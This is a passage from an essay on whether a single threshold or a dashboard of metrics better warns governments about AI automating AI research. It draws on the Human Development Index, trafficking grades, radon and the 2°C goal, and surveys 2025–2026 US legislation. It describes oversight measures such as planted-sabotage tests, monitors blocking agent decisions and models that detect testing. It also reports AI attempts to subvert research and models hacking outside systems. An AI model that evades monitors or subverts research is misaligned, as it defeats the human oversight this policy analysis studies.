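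The right policy depends on the answer. Chan and colleagues mention three decisions governments may face: which reports to require, whether to insist on a minimum of human involvement, and where to set regulatory thresholds. A government would also want to know whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as everything else. If it is, slowing everything down may gain little. If safety research lags, a government could pay for more of it or restrict the rest.

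### What goes on a dashboard

The 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose can be grouped by the main question each helps answer, though several help answer more than one.

| Question | Metrics | What would cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the research can AI do, and how much does it do? | Scores on research tasks; AI working alone compared with people and mixed teams; number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research spending | AI alone does best, the company employs fewer researchers, and spending moves from salaries to computing |
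| How fast is AI improving, and does safety keep up? | Computing power needed for a given score; staff estimates of their own productivity | The computing power needed drops quickly, and safety teams gain less than others |
| Can people still check the work? | Tests with planted sabotage; defects found later in AI's work; how researchers spend their time | Reviewers miss more, or spend less time reviewing |
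| How much checking does the work need? | Tests for misaligned behavior; real attempts by AI to subvert research; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; actions that AI may take without approval | Incidents increase while AI gets more freedom |

Some of these indicators would take a company very little effort, because it already knows how many researchers it employs and what it spends on computing. The retrospective count of defects measures the oversight gap most directly, but it also takes the most effort, because somebody has to label work by how closely people reviewed it and then look for defects they missed. Tests for misaligned behavior are easier to run, but their results are harder to trust because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

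Anthropic's figures from spring 2026 show why a second measure is useful. In the second quarter, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the best model as they would without AI, and Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. An official who saw only the first number would think the speedup was at least twice as large as an official who saw only the second would. An official who saw both would know to ask why they differ.

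### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading companies to coordinate a slowdown, Anthropic published a much smaller dashboard. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic did this because it worries that people will lose track of how dangerous new models are as AI does more of the building, and that agents will start to make consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic included computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

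杨 reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that in August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research and development work, at least collaborated in more than 90%, and did none of it with full autonomy. About 30,000 agents worked at the same time. They made more than a billion decisions over the month, and monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000.

That last figure, though small, amounts to more than 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. 杨 points out that it counts only what the software stopped, so it isn't a rate of errors or of dangerous acts. If the figure halves next month, the agents may be behaving better or the software may be catching less. This indicator therefore needs a second one, such as the planted-sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose, to help distinguish between these explanations.

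The figure for computing power covers only one week. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research between July 13 and 20. Whether 6% is too little depends on what safety researchers could do with more. If the share falls to 4% next year while the total doubles, safety work will have a third more computing power but still look neglected.

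### What supporters of a line reply

When Anthropic published its three measures, Engadget's headline was "Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work" (Campbell, 2026). Supporters of a single line can say that this will happen to every dashboard, because most people will hear one number, and if the designers don't choose it, a journalist or a company's press office will. Engadget's choice was reasonable, but an accurate headline about 30,000 AI agents would have sounded more alarming, and an equally accurate one about software blocking a single decision in 47,000 would have sounded like good news.

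Supporters of a perplexity limit can also accept nearly all the criticisms of perplexity. Larsen and colleagues, who support the limit despite its gaps, think that people would probably notice blatant cheating and that companies could amend the rule as they learned. This answers the objection that the limit is incomplete, but it is less convincing against Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning. A company that responds to the limit by adopting a riskier method has not cheated, and the riskier models may already exist by the time anyone amends the rule.

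Another complaint is that people who ask for better measures can be slow to name them. Four days before Kaplan's article, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests to perplexity but had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan has since named things to measure. A government also needs to know which results should make it act, and it needs to see them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

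Suppose all 14 metrics existed and every company published them honestly. A legislator with ten minutes asks an adviser whether it is time to act. The adviser answers that AI leads more of the research than last year, reviewers catch more of the planted sabotage, safety teams have a smaller share of the computing power, and the number of serious incidents hasn't changed. All of this is true, and most of it is useful to a regulator. But the legislator still doesn't have an answer and can't explain to a voter why this month is different from the last. If the adviser just says "yes, it's time," the legislator has to trust the adviser's judgment, and opponents can easily find another adviser who reads the same 14 numbers and says no.

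## Single numbers in development, climate and household risk

The legislator who wants one answer from 14 metrics is in much the same position as someone in 1990 who wanted to know whether poor countries were doing better. The usual measure was gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents, which leaves out how long people live and whether they can read. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist who launched the United Nations' Human Development Reports that year, had plenty of better statistics, but he decided to compete with GNP by publishing another crude single number.

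### A number as vulgar as GNP

Amartya Sen, an economist who worked with Haq on the reports, recalled Haq's reasoning in The Independent. Haq was unsure about a crude index at first, but concluded that a set of tables could not displace GNP because people would still go back to GNP when they wanted a summary. He asked for a measure "of the same level of vulgarity as the GNP" that better reflected people's lives.

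The result was the Human Development Index (HDI), a composite index of health, education and income. The UN gives a country a score between 0 and 1 on each and now combines them as a geometric mean:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Until 2010 the UN took the ordinary average of the component scores, so a high score on one could fully make up for a low score on another. A country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 tied with a country scoring 0.7 on everything. Under the present formula the uneven country gets 0.62 and the even one 0.70. Neither formula is uniquely correct, because someone has to decide how much income is worth a year of life. Most people who read the ranking never learn what value was chosen.

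Sen at first opposed reducing human development to one number. According to Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005), he changed his mind because newspapers rarely noticed UN reports, but nearly every newspaper in the world covered the one with the index. That is decent evidence that the index attracted attention, though Haq's gift for promotion and the fresh subject may also have helped, and the UN never published the same report without the index for comparison. The coverage doesn't show that any government spent more on schools. In *A Decade of Human Development*, Sen (2000) warned that public acclaim is not always a sound way to judge an intellectual project.

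By 2009 Sen was arguing for a dashboard of separate indicators. That year, a commission he led with Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, set up by the French president Nicolas Sarkozy, published a report that compared measuring economic performance and social progress to driving. A driver needs to know both the car's speed and how much fuel is left, and a single gauge that added the two would be useless. The commission was especially wary of combining measures of how well people live today with measures of whether they can sustain it.

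Sen's two positions are compatible. The driver in the example already wants to read the gauges, whereas Haq was trying to reach people who weren't looking at any indicators. It may well be that one number gets a minister's attention and several are needed to decide what to do next. But the HDI is weak evidence about warnings, because it changes gradually from year to year and no one has promised to act when it reaches a particular level.

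### What the World Bank's ranking added

The World Bank's Doing Business project came closer to an experiment. It measured the time, money and paperwork a company needed for tasks such as starting up and getting permits. The Bank put data online in 2002 without ranking countries. In 2005 it listed the best and worst performers, and Bank staff explained the appeal of ranking: "As in sports, once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." In 2006 it ranked every country it covered.

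Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested whether countries cut red tape faster once the full ranking appeared. They followed 134 countries on four measures of how hard it is to start a business. All four improved more from 2006 onwards, but only two still did after adjustment for the existing trend, and the statistical evidence for both was fairly weak. The cost of starting a business was about 5% below trend, and the number of procedures about 2% below. Their model carries most of one year's value into the next, so if these effects lasted, they would build up to roughly 15% and 9%. The other two measures, waiting time and the capital a founder had to put up, showed no clear break from trend.

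Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest and note that a sharp break is hard to detect because the Bank introduced the ranking gradually. The effects could also be overstated, because the Bank ranked all the countries at once, and the ranking's influence can't be separated from that of anything else that changed for every country around 2006.

They also ran an experiment on 150 American investment professionals. Everyone read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy: 7% growth, 6% inflation, 10% unemployment and an income of $6,000 per head. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend investing, on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the rank of 130th gave ratings about one point lower than those who saw no rank. Those who saw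 30th gave ratings only 0.15 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

All the investors saw four facts, which amounted to a small dashboard, and two groups also saw a summary rank. Only the bad rank made a difference. This is encouraging for people who want to use a single number as a warning, but the rank contained information that the four facts didn't, so part of the effect may come from that information rather than the format.

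Governments took the ranking seriously. More than 50 had reform committees that used the indicators, and presidents and ministers publicly promised to reach particular ranks. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with committees made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They also climbed about one place per reform, while other countries climbed about half a place. Doshi and colleagues interpret the larger climb per reform as a sign that the committees chose reforms strategically, and compare this to teaching to the test. They cite Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, who found that the formal rules behind the ranking were largely unrelated to what companies said they experienced.

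In January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Bank had manipulated its Doing Business ranking against Chile's socialist government, then retracted the claim. In *Chart of the Week #3*, Sandefur and Wadhwa said the accusation probably wasn't credible, but they didn't trust the ranking's numbers either. The Bank abolished Doing Business in September 2021, after a law firm it had hired found that staff had altered data for China in one edition, which raised the country from 85th to 78th, and for Saudi Arabia and others in a later one. The replacement, B-READY, scores countries on several topics and publishes no overall rank.

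The ranking had influence because people paid attention to it, and that attention also created a reason to manipulate it by moving China seven places. The companies concerned would have far more at stake in an official number showing that AI research has passed a danger line than China had in those seven places.

### Falling below a line

The United States has graded other governments on human trafficking since 2001, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 the State Department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) treats the watch list as a bright line, because a country on or below it has a serious problem and, in the State Department's view, isn't doing enough about it.

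They studied which countries made all forms of trafficking a crime between 2000 and 2011. Their model compared how likely countries without such a law were to pass one in a given year, holding constant factors such as civil liberties, the number of women in parliament and what neighboring countries had done. It covered 160 countries, of which 107 passed a law.

| Grade | Chance of passing a law in a given year, compared with a country not in the report |
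|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times |

If a country outside the report had a hypothetical 3% chance of passing a law each year, its chance of passing one within five years would be 14%. That would rise to about 25% in Tier 2 and about 55% on the watch list. The bright line lies between Tier 2 and the watch list, and crossing it makes the chance in any one year about 2.6 times as high. But being in the report matters too, since even countries with top marks were more likely to act than those the United States hadn't graded. Kelley and Simmons suggest that these top-ranked countries wanted to keep their status.

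Kelley and Simmons found that the countries American officials shamed tended to be more corrupt and less free, which makes reform less likely. This is mostly the reverse of what we would expect if officials had shamed countries that were about to pass a law anyway. American aid on its own had little effect. Kelley and Simmons still don't claim to have proved that the grades caused the laws, and it is much easier to count laws against trafficking than to measure a fall in trafficking.

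The grades are also less independent than they look. The Heritage Foundation's *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* describes a Reuters investigation that found senior diplomats had disputed or overruled the trafficking office's recommendations for at least 17 countries in the 2015 edition. If the office had prevailed, China, Cuba, Malaysia and Uzbekistan would have been in Tier 3.

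A grade like this applies to a specific government. Pakistan's interior minister can see from it that Pakistan is failing, and when Pakistan came off the watch list, the ministry publicly gave the minister the credit. A warning that "AI now does most of the research" doesn't identify a government that failed. Grading governments on how well they oversee AI companies would be closer to the trafficking report, and these results support that idea better than they support a threshold for the technology.

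### A line for household radon

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and can cause lung cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends that people reduce the level in their homes if it reaches 4 picocuries per liter of air. People tend to ignore radon because it has no smell and nobody is to blame for it, so psychologists have spent years testing ways to explain radon readings.

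A risk ladder is a common chart that shows low exposures at the bottom and high ones at the top. In two experiments reported in *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine a certain level of radon or asbestos in their homes. The same level appeared a quarter of the way up the ladder for some people and three-quarters of the way up for others. The higher position made people feel more threatened in both experiments, but it changed what they intended to do in only one. Its effect on perceived threat was about as large as that of doubling the actual risk. People who choose where a dashboard's scale begins and ends have the same kind of influence over its readers.

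*Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation* (1998) reports a larger experiment that added the EPA's action level. In it, 1,402 homeowners in North and South Carolina read a fictional news story about radiation in their neighborhood, then a fictional reading for their own home. Some saw only the reading and the associated cancer risk. Others also saw a chart with the action level, a risk ladder, and comparisons with other diseases and with normal outdoor radiation. Each score below is the sum of answers to four questions and ranges from 4 to 23 for perceived threat and from 4 to 20 for intention to act.

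| Story and lifetime cancer risk | Threat: numbers only | Threat: with chart | Intention: numbers only | Intention: with chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural radon, 40 in 1,000 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| Concrete illegally made with sand from a nuclear waste site, 1 in 100,000 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Natural radiation, 1 in 100,000 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 9.1 |

People who saw only numbers were as ready to act on the nuclear waste as on the radon, although the radon was 4,000 times as dangerous. The chart made responses to the two risks differ. It raised the sense of threat from radon about as much as a tenfold increase in the risk did, and it reassured people whose risk was very low. But the only clear change in intentions to act was a decrease. The rise for radon, from 14.7 to 15.8, could have been due to chance.

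The chart had several elements, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the line. Another group saw only that their radon was 20 times the normal outdoor level, without the line, the ladder or the cancer risk. They felt at least as threatened as the group with the chart. A comparison with the normal level may therefore have much of the effect that people expect from a threshold. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, a recommended action level did help, as did explicit advice about what to do at different levels.

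The most important question for anyone designing a warning is whether people just below the line feel safe. This experiment can't answer it because nobody received a reading near 4 picocuries; the low readings were all 0.002 or less. At the study's risk rates, lifetime cancer risk is about 19.5 in 1,000 at 3.9 picocuries and about 20.5 in 1,000 at 4.1, yet only the second reading is above the official level. The line does harm if someone at 3.9 relaxes as much as the people at 0.002 did.

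ecancer's *Maps can encourage home radon testing in the right settings* reports that seeing a radon map made people in higher-risk areas more willing to test their homes, made no difference in low-to-medium areas, and made nonsmokers in the lowest-risk areas slightly less willing. Ellen Peters, who studies science communication, suggested that people may read "low risk" as "no need to do anything." But neither a color on a map nor a neighbor's reading is a good reason to skip the test.

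Simpler formats don't always work better, either. Design hardly mattered in the American map study, but *New EPA Radon Risk Map Motivates Household Testing*, from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, found that the best design raised the number of people highly willing to test by 72% over the existing map. That design used three risk categories and stated the risk as a frequency, such as one home in five. *Communicating radon risk effectively* reports that when researchers gave 2,300 homeowners one of six explanations of radon, the one-page fact sheet did badly.

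These results are stated intentions, mostly about hypothetical houses, and a homeowner's decision about spending $300 differs from a legislature's decision to act. I put most weight on the asymmetry. If it carries over to AI, regular announcements that AI is still far below the danger line will calm people more reliably than the eventual crossing will move them to act.

### Two degrees or several vital signs

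In 2010 governments meeting in Cancún recognized a goal of keeping global warming below 2°C. Four years later the political scientist David Victor and Charles Kennel, a former associate administrator of NASA, proposed replacing it with a set of "vital signs", such as greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat, polar temperatures and an index of extreme events.

In *Ditch the 2C warming goal* (2014), Victor and Kennel objected to the goal partly because nobody controls the temperature directly. Kennel said in a university summary of the paper that diplomats who negotiate a temperature goal "do not know what they are signing up to." A minister can be held to a promise about power stations, but can always say that the temperature depends on everyone else. Victor and Kennel also complained, in a passage quoted by edie, that the goal let politicians "pretend that they are organising for action"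 while most did little.

The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014), in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, replied that climate change brings many risks but governments can't negotiate many long-term goals, so they need one indicator that covers most of the risks. He chose temperature because it is closely tied both to human effects on the climate and to most of the damage. A limit on greenhouse gases would be less directly tied to the damage. Estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.5 to 4.5°C, and governments might have to renegotiate a greenhouse gas limit each time scientists revised those estimates. With a temperature limit, they would keep the goal and change only the plan for emissions.

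Rahmstorf wasn't against other indicators. The German advisory council that first proposed the 2°C limit had proposed limits on sea-level rise and ocean acidification alongside it. But he feared that a new argument about the foundations, a year before the Paris summit, would cause years of delay. Another critic, Joe Romm, wrote that more vital signs would just give people "more things to argue about."

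Victor answered in The New York Times' *Getting Over the 2 Degree Limit on Global Warming* (2014) that he couldn't think of any complex policy that governments run on one indicator. Central banks, for example, don't set interest rates based on a single number. He also argued that a goal works only if what it measures responds within a few years to what people do, and temperature doesn't. He said the science was compatible with many goals, and 2°C won because activists needed a "tote board" number to push governments with. He added that he would have done the same in their place.

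That concession is the best evidence in the dispute that a single number has political force, since it comes from the number's leading critic. But it is about getting governments to adopt a goal. The example of central banks doesn't refute it, because a central bank, like the driver in the 2009 report, already has the authority and the wish to act.

*Scientists weigh in on 2C target for curbing global warming* (Pidcock, 2014) collected reactions from climate scientists, and Rahmstorf noted that none of them agreed with Victor and Kennel. A review described by IIASA (2015), a research institute in Austria, also favored temperature as the measure but noted that science alone can't decide what level is safe. In Paris in December 2015, governments kept temperature as the single measure, agreeing to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C.

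No one can know whether the temperature goal produced more action than the vital signs would have, because there is no comparison case. In 2015 IIASA projected 3 to 5°C of warming by 2100. The UN's 2025 estimate, based on current policies, was 2.8°C. The goal may explain some of that improvement, but solar panels also became very cheap.

### What happened at 1.5°C

On January 10, 2025, the European Union's climate service, Copernicus, announced that 2024 had been about 1.6°C warmer than preindustrial times, the first calendar year above 1.5°C. The news made headlines around the world. Most reports correctly added that the world had not yet broken the Paris limit, which refers to a long-term average rather than a single year.

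In 2014 Rahmstorf had dismissed this kind of uncertainty. Natural variation moves a year's temperature by about 0.1°C, and he saw no problem if nobody could tell whether warming had reached 1.9 or 2.1°C. He was right about the physics, but the planet warms by roughly 0.2°C a decade, so 0.1°C represents about five years of warming, which is longer than most governments last. Scientists usually average temperatures over 20 years and date the crossing to the middle of that period, so by that convention they can't confirm it until ten years afterwards. A threshold that people can only identify in hindsight can't work as a warning, and laboratory games about climate thresholds also suggest that people cooperate much less when they don't know exactly where the threshold is.

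Governments' next actions don't look like a response to an alarm. Ten days after the announcement, Donald Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement, as he had promised before the figure came out. In February, only about a dozen of the agreement's 195 parties met the deadline for new climate pledges, though many more submitted theirs later that year. In October, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the world would overshoot 1.5°C. At the climate summit in Belém in November, governments kept 1.5°C as their aim, discussed limiting the size and length of the overshoot, and failed to agree on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels.

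The goal survived, but its meaning changed from "stay below 1.5°C" to "go above it by as little as possible and come back," which has no obvious point at which anyone has failed. Throp and Laybourn (2023) had already suggested in *Global warming*, after temperatures had temporarily passed 1.5°C that year, that governments should choose which tipping points they want to avoid. That would replace one line with several, which is close to Victor and Kennel's original position.

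The trafficking grades indicate that a line can keep its force after a country crosses it. In the first year after a country first dropped to the watch list or below, it was only 1.3 times as likely to pass a law as before, a difference that could be chance. It was 1.7 times as likely in the second year and 2.1 times as likely in the third. Parliaments are slow, which probably explains the delay.

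The difference may be that a country could get off the watch list. It knew roughly what the State Department wanted, it could make the changes alone, and a new report came out every summer. No government can bring warming back below 1.5°C alone or before the next election. A line for AI research automation would be more like the 1.5°C limit, because a company can't lose the knowledge of how to automate its research once it has it.

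## What has moved legislators and the public on AI in 2025 and 2026

No government has declared an AI capability dangerous in advance and then watched AI reach it, so AI politics has no equivalent of the year above 1.5°C. People have issued many other warnings, and some of the ways members of Congress can respond are much harder than others. A statement takes an afternoon, while a bill takes weeks of staff time. A vote needs the consent of whoever controls the schedule, and a law needs both chambers and usually the president. In 2025 and 2026, the most alarming warnings led to many statements and several bills but, by early December 2026, to no federal law on the dangers they described.

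### What passed in 2025

In 2025, Congress passed an AI law that addressed a visible harm. The Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored it after teenagers described how classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. The House passed it 409 to 2. Nobody needed a threshold or an indicator to recognize the harm, because the victims could describe it.

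Senator Ted Cruz championed a budget bill measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote protected states' existing powers but added no new rules.

Two states then used those powers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an ambitious safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. After they reported, he signed a milder law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a clear line that determines who has to report rather than when to worry. A year and a half of argument among specialists probably did more to bring about these laws than any single alarming event.

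### June 2026: several figures and a request

Anthropic's June post, *When AI builds itself*, was closer to a dashboard of indicators. It gave figures on how much of the company's coding and research AI was doing, and asked that the world have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, found the post short on specifics. Anthropic cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and wrote that the leading companies would all have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. It didn't propose what level of any indicator should trigger the slowdown. It also hedged its main claim, saying that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

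Critics attacked Anthropic's motives. The company had confidentially filed to go public days before, and two months earlier it had announced a model, Mythos, that it said was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown anyway. A reader could accept every figure in the post and still dismiss the warning, because Anthropic stood to gain from looking both powerful and responsible.

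### September 2026: one sentence

Jacob Coxon published his post on Tuesday, September 8. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, the last four months at Anthropic, and gave up his Anthropic equity when he left. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

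Members of Congress made statements within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill, which would require developers to build in a "kill switch" that lets a person shut an AI system down. But Solender noted that the House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections, and that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring up a narrow bill on data centers. Many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won.

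The Senate looked more promising. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Two days later, Amodei called for a slowdown (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). AI shares fell worldwide the following Monday. That same day, Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

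By September 15 senators had three other bills, from John Kennedy, Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed mandatory federal testing a year earlier. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that they were now pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but didn't expect a quick result. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window to act before the elections "essentially shut."

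They were right. On September 29, three weeks after Coxon's post, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that no committee would take up their bill before the election. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance of passing by then was a weak one on AI's effect on electricity costs. This is another harm voters can notice without anyone measuring it for them, because they get an electricity bill every month.

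### What the bills would ban

The proposals differ most in how they identify the danger. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes one of them, a set of principles from Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

| Proposal | What it would ban or require | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | "Reasonable" precautions against harm | Talks at a standstill on September 29 |
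| Kill-switch bills by Kennedy in the Senate and by Lieu and Moran in the House | A way for people to shut AI systems down | No broad AI bill scheduled in either chamber in mid-September |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | No superintelligence, and no systems with listed "precursor" traits | Introduced in September, not law by December |
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | No models that improve themselves or alter their own goals or controls | Planned as of September 28 |
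| Cantwell's framework | A federal role in testing | Principles published on October 7 |

The draft that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating with Cruz and Klobuchar would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Rozen could not determine what would count as reasonable. The draft set no clear line, which makes it a "some gas" rule in Schelling's terms. Negotiators also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, with an appeal to the federal courts, and stopping states from enforcing some of their own AI laws.

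Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, went to the other extreme. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. If the bill banned only superintelligence, no one could prove that a company had broken the ban until the superintelligence existed. The bill's list of precursor traits draws the line earlier, but also closer to ordinary products. In November, the magazine Reason published an article with a headline claiming that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Reason also reported that Casar was by then calling a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Sanders kept to the broad version, and Newsweek reported that he called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December.

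Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The agency would license model training and receive reports from independent auditors stationed inside every leading company. Employees who knowingly disabled a safeguard could face criminal charges.

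This definition is the closest of them to AI research automation, but it is hard to apply to AI companies because a model usually helps build its successor rather than rewriting itself. In August, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research, none of it with full autonomy. A prosecutor would argue that Claude was improving itself through its successor, while Anthropic's lawyers would point to the people who approved each step. Congress could settle this by choosing a percentage and writing it into the law.

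The proposal with the vaguest test had the most powerful backers, since Thune controls the Senate's schedule and Cruz chairs the committee that would consider the bill. Members with no control over the schedule proposed the bans. This may be weak evidence of whether bright lines appeal to politicians, because a legislator whose bill isn't going to pass is free to choose the line that is easiest to argue for. By early December, Congress had made none of these proposals law. On December 4, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described what Democrats hoped to do.

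### The White House accord

On the day the Senate talks stalled, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys advanced models should monitor their capabilities and behavior, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but Trump called it morally binding. He also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which may make it harder to explain what the Sanders bill bans.

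The accord has no threshold and no published indicators. Information goes no further than the company's board, so if an auditor discovered that AI research was running out of control, the accord would not require anyone to tell the government. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes both events and the disagreement among those present about what had been signed. Amodei called the accord "a start," while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

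The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Altman cited that promise in November. They also acknowledged in the accord that laws may eventually make sense.

### A committee to study it

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, responded to Coxon by proposing a select committee, a temporary panel that Congress sets up for one subject. Lieu had privately suggested the same to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Jeffries had not decided whether to create one if his party won. Solender found wide support for the idea, but also some resentment from members whose committees might lose jurisdiction.

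The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, has since tied the proposal directly to AI research automation. Its paper *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the threat is serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively, through a committee with members from both chambers. One panel could learn enough to read a set of indicators properly, which few members have time to do. It could also be a way to put off a decision. A senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked the idea because the panel could "do that work for me." In December the committee was still a proposal.

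### The chart with hours on it

METR's time horizon is the one AI number that people outside the field might recognize. METR published its chart in March 2025 and found that the horizon, measured in minutes and hours, had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

METR's chart quickly reached people in government. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, used the chart's trend to estimate its dates. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, reported to governments that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

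Half an hour is far below METR's own headline figure around that time, which was 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure is for a 50% success rate. At 80%, METR's figure for the same model drops to 27 minutes. The first figure is more than ten times the second, and an official could truthfully cite either one, depending on whether they wanted to alarm people or calm them.

Many readers also thought the hours measured how long a model can work on its own. They measure how long a task takes a human expert, and the model may finish it in a few minutes. A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all five-hour jobs, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that are easy to score. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI." If most readers misunderstand the number, it may be less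 legible than it seems, though they did understand the direction of the trend.

Then the models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, which is why its range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. METR can add longer tasks, but it has to pay experts to spend days or weeks on each one, while the models' time horizon doubles every few months. Some people now infer time horizons from other scores, as the post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does. These estimates may be statistically sound, but they are no longer direct measurements from timed tasks. So in September, when Congress was paying attention, the time horizon, the best-known number in AI, was least precise for the strongest models. Khanna consulted METR while preparing his bill, and the ban he came up with depends on what a model does rather than on its time horizon.

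### What polls and experiments have asked

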